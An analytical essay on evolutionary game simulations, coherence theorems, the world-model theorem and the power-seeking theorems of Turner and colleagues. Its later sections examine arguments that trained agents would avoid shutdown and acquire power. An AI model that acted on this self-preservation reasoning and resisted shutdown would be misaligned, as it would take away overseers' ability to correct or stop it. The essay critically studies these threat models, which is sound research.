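Huberman and Glance's result probably shows less than it first appears to. When they let players act on out-of-date scores, some cooperation returned, and longer delays produced more of it. Simultaneous updating is also realistic for some species. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, which compares both methods, treats it as a model of populations whose generations do not overlap. In later simulations with several update rules, placing players on a grid did help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only for a narrow range of payoffs. Nowak and May's mechanism is therefore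 real but much less general than their patterns suggested.

The same choice caused trouble in a model by Joshua Epstein, who holds that explaining a pattern means producing it in a simulation. In his 1998 model, agents wander a grid, play the prisoner's dilemma with those they meet, and die or reproduce according to their scores. Radax and Rengs (2009), in *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, rebuilt it from his published description. They found seven details that were unclear or worth varying, such as when dead agents leave the grid. They tried two options for each, which made 2⁷ = 128 versions, and ran each version 30 times.

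The general result survived, since cooperators still flourished. But in Epstein's basic setting, 127 of the 128 versions differed significantly from the reported averages of 779 cooperators and 121 defectors. The only version that matched used simultaneous updating, although Epstein had explicitly said that his agents acted one at a time. Without the original code, Radax and Rengs could not establish what his program had done.

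### Extortion

So far, proofs and replications have mostly corrected simulations. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average scores, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. Three decades of tournaments had not revealed this. Strategies that force such a relationship are called zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. Some of them are extortionate, meaning that they guarantee the player a larger share of any gains than the opponent.

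For example, one such strategy always gains three times as much as its opponent, where a gain is the average score above the 1 point that both get from mutual defection. The table gives the strategy's chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of a round. The third column gives the difference between that chance and the strategy's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection.

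| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Chance of cooperating next | Difference from last move | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperated, defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Defected, cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is always 26 times the third. Over a long game the third column must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. So the last column must also average zero, which means the extortioner gains three times as much as the opponent, whatever the opponent does. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it about 1.91 points per round while the extortioner gets 3.73.

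Tournaments missed this because they only compare the strategies that people enter, and nobody would be likely to guess the probabilities in the table. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, note that other researchers had found such strategies earlier. They also point out that Tit for Tat is technically one of them, with an extortion factor of 1, which is why it always ends up level with its opponent in a long game.

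Press and Dyson concluded that these strategies would dominate any opponent that evolves to increase its own score. Adami and Hintze showed that this doesn't follow once the strategies compete in a population. If two of the extortioners in the table meet, each must gain three times as much as the other. That is possible only if both gain nothing above the baseline, so they get 1 point each.

Their main example is a different zero-determinant strategy, which holds every opponent to an average of 2 points. They matched it against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The zero-determinant player wins every direct contest, by about 2.45 points to 2. But it also holds copies of itself to 2 points, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. Both types therefore score the same against a zero-determinant player, and Pavlov scores higher against Pavlov (3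 points to about 2.45), so Pavlov takes over whatever the starting proportions.

This follows from the payoffs alone. Adami and Hintze also simulated it, with 1,024 agents who met at random, and the results broadly agreed with their equations. They learned more from simulations with mutation. Their equations predicted that the zero-determinant strategy would narrowly beat a generous strategy called GC, because it scores 2.125 against GC while GC scores 2.11 against itself. But when populations that started with only the zero-determinant strategy could mutate, they evolved into GC. Most mutants of a zero-determinant strategy lose its special property, and a calculation with two fixed strategies doesn't include those mutants.

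Generous zero-determinant strategies, which forgive defectors, do better. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that they do well in all but the smallest evolving populations. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's earlier tournament to the 1980 programs, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first and Tit for Tat came fourth.

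Extortion can still succeed outside an evolving population. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer programs. The extortionate programs did better than the generous ones when the games were long enough and the people knew they were playing a computer. This doesn't contradict Adami and Hintze, because the programs never had to play against copies of themselves.

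### Which checks found which faults

The proofs were most useful for strategies that no one had entered in a tournament and lengths of time that no one had simulated. They were much less informative about which of many possible outcomes would occur. The folk theorem allows both cooperation and constant defection, and the Markov chain argument allows a norm to hold most of the time or hardly ever. Researchers needed simulations to find out how often each outcome occurred in a particular model.

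The methods of checking a simulation also differed in what they could find. Repeating the second tournament with new random numbers showed how much Tit for Tat's victory depended on luck, whereas Knight and colleagues found the bug in Champion's program by inspecting its code. Rebuilding the norms model and Epstein's model from their descriptions exposed choices that the published papers had left open. Rerunning Nowak and May's original program would have kept producing the same patterns, so someone had to suspect the assumption of simultaneous updating and change it to find out that the result depended on it.

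## What do theorems about ideal rational agents establish?

The folk theorem and the other proofs about cooperation concerned a single game. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have often relied on more general theorems, which cover any agent that chooses rationally, whatever its options. The best known was proved by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. A newer theorem, from 2025, assumes only that an agent is good at reaching its goals.

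### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The older theorem is about preferences among lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery too. To find a lottery's expected utility, you multiply the utility of each outcome (a number for how much the agent wants it) by its probability and add the results. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 6 and 10. A 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst has an expected utility of 7, so an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers this gamble to a guarantee of the middle outcome.

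Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an expected utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy four axioms, for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- **Completeness.** The agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
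- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The agent doesn't have to calculate utilities. It only has to choose as if it did.

The theorem does not imply that a real agent will satisfy the axioms. AI safety researchers have tried to fill this gap with coherence arguments. They argue that violating the axioms will sometimes leave an agent worse off by its own standards, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will avoid this and therefore behave like an expected utility maximizer. They often add that such a maximizer would probably seek power and resist being switched off.

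### A money pump, and the step that needs completeness

The usual defence of the axioms is a money pump, a series of trades that loses money for an agent whose preferences violate them. Gustafsson (2022) gives a simple one in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 for each swap it prefers. It starts with A and £10, and pays £1 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. It now has A and £7, and after two more rounds it has A and £1.

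This pump rules out only cyclic preferences, and transitivity requires more than that. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C. This violates transitivity without creating a cycle. If the agent's preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between A and C, so adding a small bonus to C should make it prefer C to A. If the bonus is small enough, the agent will still prefer B to C with the bonus, which completes the cycle and makes the pump work. Without completeness, the argument fails because the agent may still have no preference between A and C after the bonus.

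In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses the term "preferential gap" for a lack of preference that differs from indifference. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might have no preference, and might still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. If they had been indifferent, the dollar would have made them prefer the egg.

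A money pump can also exploit incomplete preferences. Suppose the agent owns the egg and $100, and a trader offers the album for both. The agent has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and if the agent accepts again, it has lost $100.

Thornley points out that the agent need not make these trades. It could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the $100 for the album, it would then refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness,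 so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

One critic replied that when an agent has no preference between two things, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps the money pump, and the agent won't object. This is true if the agent chooses arbitrarily and forgets what it has given up, but not if it remembers, which is a modest requirement for an advanced AI. The critic also appealed to the complete class theorem, which links undominated policies to expected utility, but Thornley had already noted that this theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

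Another commenter made a better suggestion. An agent with preferential gaps might behave as if it had rolled a die before the game to pick a utility function, and then maximized that function throughout. The agent that takes the album and keeps it acts just like one that wanted the album most all along. Expected utility theory might then describe each game well enough, although nobody could predict from one game which utility function the agent would act on in the next. (Some researchers hope to use preferential gaps to design agents that don't resist shutdown.)

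### Would an advanced AI need to avoid money pumps?

The philosopher Adam Bales has challenged the coherence argument on broader grounds. He notes that nobody has produced a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. That may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Gustafsson likewise claims to have compelling pumps only for the first three axioms.

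Bales also doubts that immunity to money pumps would help an agent much. A money pump requires somebody who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right goods to trade. A swindler can more easily lie about what is for sale, which also works on a perfect expected utility maximizer. Gaining immunity by maximizing expected utility over a detailed description of the world also takes an impractical amount of computation. Companies whose boards decide by majority vote can have circular preferences (the Condorcet paradox), yet they survive in competitive markets.

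Bales still thinks that the pressure to make AI systems competent could push them towards expected utility maximization, especially in situations they meet often. The argument doesn't seem to support a much stronger claim. Bales's claim is a prediction about what developers and training will produce, so the evidence for it has to come from studying them.

Even a successful coherence argument would leave a further problem, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. The agent that paid £3 to get back to A faced three offers, each of which it could accept or refuse, so there were eight possible histories. If the history in which it accepted all three offers has a utility of 1 and the other seven have a utility of 0, the agent maximized its utility. A similar utility function exists for an agent that refused every offer, or one that accepted only the second. So if utility can depend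 on the whole history, learning that an AI maximizes expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour.

To get predictions, a modeller has to restrict the utility function, for instance by assuming that the agent cares only about what it owns at the end. With that restriction, paying £3 to finish where you started is a failure. But the axioms don't establish whether a given AI cares only about final outcomes, which is an empirical question. Bales suggests looking for restrictions in how current systems are trained, or in general reasons to expect simple utility functions. We would probably learn more about an AI's behaviour from either of these than from the theorem.

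### A theorem about competence

The newer theorem avoids these problems by assuming nothing about preferences. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can't become good at a wide range of tasks without learning how its environment works.

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out every step of a repair or go and alert an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

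The theorem measures competence by a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

A world model, in this paper, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see how the agent would act on each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies:

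|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most about 0.11. At a depth of 501, it is at most 0.03. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may fail at most of what it tries, must encode P to within about 0.03 if its guarantee extends to a depth of 5,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the permitted error is 0.02, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

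### Recovering the model from the policy

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first move. For example, a robot can push a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. It meets its goal if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the best it can do is press the button for the likelier outcome.

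| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

A good robot switches from blue to red at k = 7. The procedure subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With a hundred pushes, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. The robot doesn't have to be perfect. If δ is 0.2, it must still switch at 7, because pressing the wrong button at 6 or 7 would give it less than two-thirds of the best available chance.

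Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue goals only one step ahead. Such an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know the probability.

The accompanying experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Richens and colleagues trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps in that environment. They then queried the agents with goals of different depths, using a simpler version of the procedure. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

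| Goal depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's premise for any useful δ. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents that did well on average. This finding is useful because it suggests that the result doesn't fail as soon as its premise is false, which the proof could not have shown.

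The experiment doesn't test the paper's most striking claim, that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, because its agents were model-based. According to the appendix, each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The procedure did not have access to those estimates, but Richens and colleagues already knew they existed. The levelling off in the table fits this. An agent with 10,000 steps tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03, so most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. A more demanding test would use agents trained without any explicit model.

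### How far the theorem reaches

Some of the theorem's assumptions can be relaxed. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent with a δ of 1/2 could flip a coin between the buttons every time and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to handle goals that offer two alternative sequences, a far smaller set than the original theorem requires.

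The result extends to partly hidden environments, even ones where every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". It holds because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. With no time limit, an agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state, so it needs knowledge only for its first decision, about which option is likelier. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, or if its goals referred only to what it can observe. The result may therefore not apply to most real tasks, which have deadlines.

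*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether one failure rate can describe an agent's competence. It proves that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions using only the goal and the current state, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, at which it does worse than δ allows. So although the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, no such agent can keep the same δ while n grows without limit. The proof does not cover agents that remember their history.

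Lu and colleagues suggest testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that books flights may need an accurate model of the payment page but not of the airline's careers page. This is a more realistic picture of how AI systems succeed, but the procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so testers can only certify an agent in an environment whose probabilities they already know.

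The assumption that every state is reachable from every other matters especially for AI safety, because it means the agent can never do anything irreversible. This excludes the shutdown state in the three-outcome example, which the agent cannot leave. An agent might satisfy the theorem's premise in everything it can practise repeatedly and still know little about irreversible mistakes.

### Why a premise about competence is easier to apply

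To apply a theorem to a real system, someone has to check that the system satisfies the theorem's premises. For the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, that means checking preferences over every possible lottery, and one can always explain away an apparent violation by redescribing what the agent wants. Richens and colleagues say their starting point is more defensible because "competence can be measured". A tester can give an agent goals and count how often it achieves them.

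The premise about competence also comes in degrees. An agent with δ = 0.2 gets a slightly worse bound than one with δ = 0.1, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has no version for an agent whose preferences are 90% complete. The probabilities recovered from a competent agent also have to be nearly correct about the environment. Representation theorems, by contrast, can assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random, and those beliefs may have nothing to do with how the world works.

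Measuring δ is still hard because the tester has to know the highest probability of success that any agent could achieve, and nobody knows that for most tasks outside a toy world. Competence on a benchmark also doesn't imply competence on the either-or goals in the proof. A language model that can repair software might be very bad at deciding whether a test will fail at most six times in ten.

It is also easy to read too much into the conclusion. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The preprint's title says that general agents "contain" world models, but the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), is easier to misread as a claim about how to build agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose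 agents, then trains a language model to simulate agents' environments. That may be a good idea, but the theorem doesn't support it over the alternatives, because if competent agents always contain a world model, a developer who trains for competence alone will get one anyway.

### Can mathematics come first?

Theorems like these are the main product of agent foundations. In *Agent foundations*, Altair defends the field partly by arguing that agency is independent of its substrate, so researchers can study it without examining any particular machine. Altair thinks we already know the laws that govern AI systems, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and that we lack an understanding of what follows from them, not data. Altair also points out that cosmologists worked out a precise theory of the early universe without being able to experiment on it.

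The world-model theorem supports part of this. It holds for any agent that is competent enough, regardless of how its developers built or trained it, so substrate doesn't matter for this one property. This is because the theorem's premise and conclusion are both about behaviour in an environment.

But knowing the laws doesn't guarantee that anyone can work out their consequences. One reader of Altair's essay suggested that agents may be more like the complex systems that researchers can only understand by observing or simulating them. Galan and Izquierdo, for example, knew every rule in Axelrod's norms model but had to run it to find out how often the norm would collapse.

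Expected utility theory has no way to correct its answer for an agent that is slightly irrational, so a user can't tell whether that answer is slightly off or completely wrong. This weakens a common defence of ideal agents, which compares them to the frictionless surfaces of elementary mechanics. Those surfaces don't exist, but they are a very useful idealization, and mechanics can also correct for friction. A block on a 30-degree slope accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared without friction, and at about 4.05, or 17% less, if the coefficient of friction is 0.1. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does better than expected utility theory here, since δ enters its bound much as friction enters the equation for the block.

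The harshest critic in the discussion under Altair's essay compared agent foundations to string theory, arguing that both fields have chosen subjects that protect them from testing. String theory makes its distinctive predictions about energies far beyond any experiment, and agent foundations researchers study idealized superintelligent systems. In the critic's view, researchers in both fields use existing particles and AI systems mainly as something to fit their theories to. The critic added that early computer scientists could at least expect to build computers one day and try out their ideas.

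Altair replied that the actual goal is a general theory of agency that will make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work, Altair doesn't have such a theory yet and so sees nothing to test. The critic answered that the field's persistent failure to connect its ideal models to real systems is a reason to doubt the models.

Another researcher predicted that language models would approximate Solomonoff induction reasonably well without extra training, and later reported that an experiment apparently confirmed this. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of forecasting that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The researcher considers the connection very loose, but it shows that ideas from the field can lead to experiments on existing AI.

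Another exchange was about which sciences agent foundations resembles. Its defenders often cite the astronomers who insisted that planets move in simple curves. Those astronomers wrongly believed the curves were circles, but they were closer to the truth than anyone who thought planetary motion was too messy for mathematics. The AI researcher Richard Ngo once objected that planets are an unusually easy case, and that people studying what makes start-ups succeed learn more from experience than from elegant equations. Ngo has since moved much closer to the defenders' view. Critics add that we remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. A defender replied that most experiments are forgotten too.

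The critics' best point is still that mathematics alone can't show when a theorem is about the wrong kind of agent. But the comparison with string theory goes too far. Cifuentes's work, which came out of Altair's own research group, Dovetail, builds on a theorem whose premise researchers can check, at least roughly, on existing agents. Although no experiment could refute that theorem, experiments can show which agents it applies to, and string theorists have no similar experiments to run.

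## Do the power-seeking theorems predict how trained agents behave?

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to do many of the same things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. Critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, replied that the argument attributes human drives to machines. In their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues examined whether the conclusion follows without assuming such drives.

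### Power as an average

Turner and colleagues say that an agent has power if it can achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state in a Markov decision process, they draw a reward function (an assignment of a reward to every state) at random and work out the most reward an agent starting there could collect. They then average over many possible draws. They leave out the reward of the starting state, because the agent has no control over already being there, and rescale the total so that it stays finite:

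POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

Here V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can visit the other state but must come straight back, the power for a very patient agent is 7/12, because it can spend at most half its time in the other state.

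The definition of an optimal agent doesn't imply that it seeks power. In one example in the paper, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Every place where the agent could settle after going north-east is also open to it after going north. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for most of them it is a detour.

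### What "most reward functions" means

A state's power depends on which reward functions are likely. If every likely reward function rewards only shutdown, then shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't rely on any particular distribution over reward functions, and they got one by counting permutations. They take a reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way, and they call the resulting set of functions its orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour going right over going left if, in every orbit, at least as many functions favour right as favour left.

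The proof pairs each reward function that makes left better with one that makes right better. Suppose the region on the right contains a copy of the region on the left, meaning that we can swap the states of the two regions so that every course available to the agent on the left becomes one available on the right. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping its rewards in the same way gives one that makes right strictly better. Different reward functions have different partners, so at least as many of them favor right as favor left, and any extra options on the right can only add to the number that favor right.

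Exact copies of this kind are rare. The condition is much easier to meet if the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, because then all that matters is where it ends up. Turner and colleagues prove that, for such an agent and any given state, most reward functions favour settling somewhere else, provided there are enough other places to settle. This applies equally to shutdown and to a robot idling at a particular spot on the floor. But the robot can pass through that spot and move on, whereas it cannot leave shutdown, so to settle elsewhere it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

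They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. At one point, going left kills the player and leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues concluded that agents maximizing their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. But they also stated that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, partly because in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole situation.

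### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument applies even to agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing a setting, such as the utility function, can redirect their choices. In a version of Pac-Man with only three endings, an agent that assigns a utility of 10 to death, 5 to eating a cherry and 0 to eating an apple chooses death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. For every setting that leads to death, these swaps therefore produce two that lead to survival.

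An agent is n-retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if n different permutations each turn every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second, and no two of the resulting settings are the same. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for such an agent, at least n times as many settings in every orbit favour the second set as favour the first.

The theorem also covers an agent that aims for the ending with the lowest utility and one that picks an ending at random. Both tend to survive, because two of the three endings involve survival. Picking moves at random is very different, and would soon get Pac-Man killed. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and randomly turning the steering wheel. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that chooses death whatever its settings.

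The power-seeking theorems do cover some learners. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring a temple, the player has five possible opening moves. Turner and Tadepalli consider a simple learner that tries moves, records the rewards and then repeats whichever looks best. They prove that at least four times as many reward settings lead it to favour another move as lead it to favour going down.

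In longer tasks, whether a learner can be retargeted depends on how well it explores. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the game's first room, so rewards outside that room cannot affect what it learns, and nobody can retarget it to leave. If an algorithm could explore three more rooms but stayed in the first for a key because keys gave more reward than swords, swapping the two rewards would send it out to find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce more retargetable agents, and therefore stronger tendencies to seek power.

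Retargetability is a much better premise than optimality because researchers can test it. They can change the reward, retrain the agent and see whether its behaviour changes to match. But the conclusion is still about how many settings lead to power-seeking, which doesn't give the probability that a trained agent will seek power, because developers don't choose settings at random.

### Two changes to the shutdown example

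The result in the three-outcome shutdown example depends heavily on these premises. Continuing was optimal with probability 2/3, as long as all three rewards came from the same distribution.

Suppose the rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the developers add a bonus of 0.5 for shutdown. If the original shutdown reward is x, continuing is optimal only when the better of the other two rewards exceeds x + 0.5. This has probability 1 − (x + 0.5)² when x is at most 0.5, and is impossible when x is higher. Integrating from x = 0 to x = 0.5 gives the overall probability that continuing is optimal, which is 1/2 − 7/24 = 5/24, or about 21%. The agent still chooses optimally, but the bonus breaks the assumption that every end state's reward has the same distribution.

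The theorem of Turner and colleagues still holds in this example, because permuting the rewards also moves the bonus. Continuing is optimal with probability 5/24 when the bonus is on shutdown, and with probability 43/48, or about 90%, when it is on either of the continuing states. Continuing is therefore more likely than not to be optimal in two of the three placements, and its average probability across all three is exactly 2/3. But developers who put the bonus on shutdown did so on purpose, so we learn very little about their agent from the other two placements.

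The simple learner from the first section tries each opening move once and then repeats the better one. Without the bonus, it continues with probability 1/2. This case drops the assumption of optimal choice but keeps the rewards the same.

Even if the learner chose "continue" a thousand times, ending up in a random state each time, and compared its average reward with the reward for shutdown, it would still continue half the time when the rewards are evenly spread. A learner that tried each of the three end states once and could return to the best would continue two times in three. It would continue more often because it could steer towards a particular end state, which DQN could not do in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

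### Spherical cows

In an online exchange with Richard Ngo, Alexander Turner, who was lead author on both papers, argued that it makes sense to understand optimal behaviour first because it is easier to analyse than any other kind. Ngo objected that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and take infinite computation. He compared it to a cheat sheet, which gives the right answer every time but isn't a skill. He added that people can say useful things about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, without knowing what optimal StarCraft play looks like.

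Turner replied that starting with a simplified model and then adding the differences that matter works better than refusing to simplify. He compared this to the physicists' joke about treating a cow as a sphere. Ngo answered that Turner's model also made an extreme assumption that changed its prediction, as if the spherical cow were infinitely heavy. Such a model might seem to predict that the cow would roll downhill, but it actually predicts that the cow would swallow the hill.

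Turner also had a better argument. If the laws of physics gave godlike powers to anyone who performed some obscure sequence of actions, performing it would be optimal for almost every goal. But a real agent would never find the sequence, so nobody should predict that it would perform it. By contrast, people can already see that avoiding shutdown would serve most goals, so a more intelligent agent could presumably see it too. Similarly, Turner didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game but was sure he wouldn't allow checkmate in two moves.

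That is a good reason to take some conclusions about optimal agents more seriously than others. It doesn't answer Ngo's other objection that a trained agent may not have the right kind of goals. Training might tend to produce agents that follow rules rather than agents that plan towards outcomes. Rule-following agents could do well on almost any reward function without wanting to stay switched on.

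Turner later conceded that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and wrote that "not listening to you about this point was a serious error." Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using their own utility function. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the trained network will try to get reward. To apply the theorems to a trained agent, someone therefore has to show how changing the reward changes the agent's eventual goals, if it has any.

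### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to supply this step. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function of its own. They call a goal training-compatible if everything the agent does in training is optimal for it. Many goals can meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

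Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards in states that the agent never visited can't affect its performance in training, so they can permute those rewards and still have a training-compatible goal. In their model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to some other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. If an agent that cares enough about the future still prefers shutdown, the shutdown reward must be larger than the reward for any of those states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states makes carrying on the better choice. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, so nine states are enough for 90%.

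The proof addresses the objection that training rules out most reward functions, but only under strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random from all those compatible with its training, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and call for work on relaxing them.

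The random choice is the hardest assumption to accept. If developers train a robot a thousand times to switch off on request, then move it to a new building where every state counts as unseen, including being switched off, the theorem gives the same 90% as it would have without any of that training. Neural networks usually treat a new situation much like similar ones they have seen, though not always in the way their developers hoped. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent went wrong by keeping a habit from training, not by picking up an arbitrary new goal.

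### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) asks what the theorems contribute to the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He points out that the argument requires more than the claim that power is useful for many goals. Agents must also be likely to pursue power, and to pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. Money is useful for almost anything, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they care about other things too.

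Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of premise shifting because they address a different claim. Their results concern avoiding shutdown, which would help explain why people couldn't stop a hostile AI but not why an AI would be hostile. Power in their sense is also compatible with harmless aims, since an agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales would have reason to put itself in a better position to do so.

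This is correct about what the theorems prove. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. But developers rely on being able to switch a system off when something else goes wrong with it, so a strong tendency to avoid shutdown would matter even in an agent with no wish to harm anyone.

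Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the counting more directly. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Thorstad argues that either this prediction is right, and there is an easy way to make AI safe, or it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that the states are much the same, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict what an agent would do.

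The three-outcome example has the same problem. Suppose we split shutdown into ten end states, according to where the robot's arm comes to rest, and let the robot choose between them. With an independent reward for each of the twelve outcomes, the probability that continuing is optimal falls from 2/3 to 2/12, or 1/6, even though we have changed only how finely we describe the robot's prospects.

A defender should accept the second half of the dilemma. An agent with goals in the outside world would care little which sheep it was counting. Accepting this keeps the ordinary argument that being switched off gets in the way of most outside goals, but gives up the claim that permutations can show this on their own, because someone has to decide, without help from the mathematics, which outcomes an agent would treat as different.

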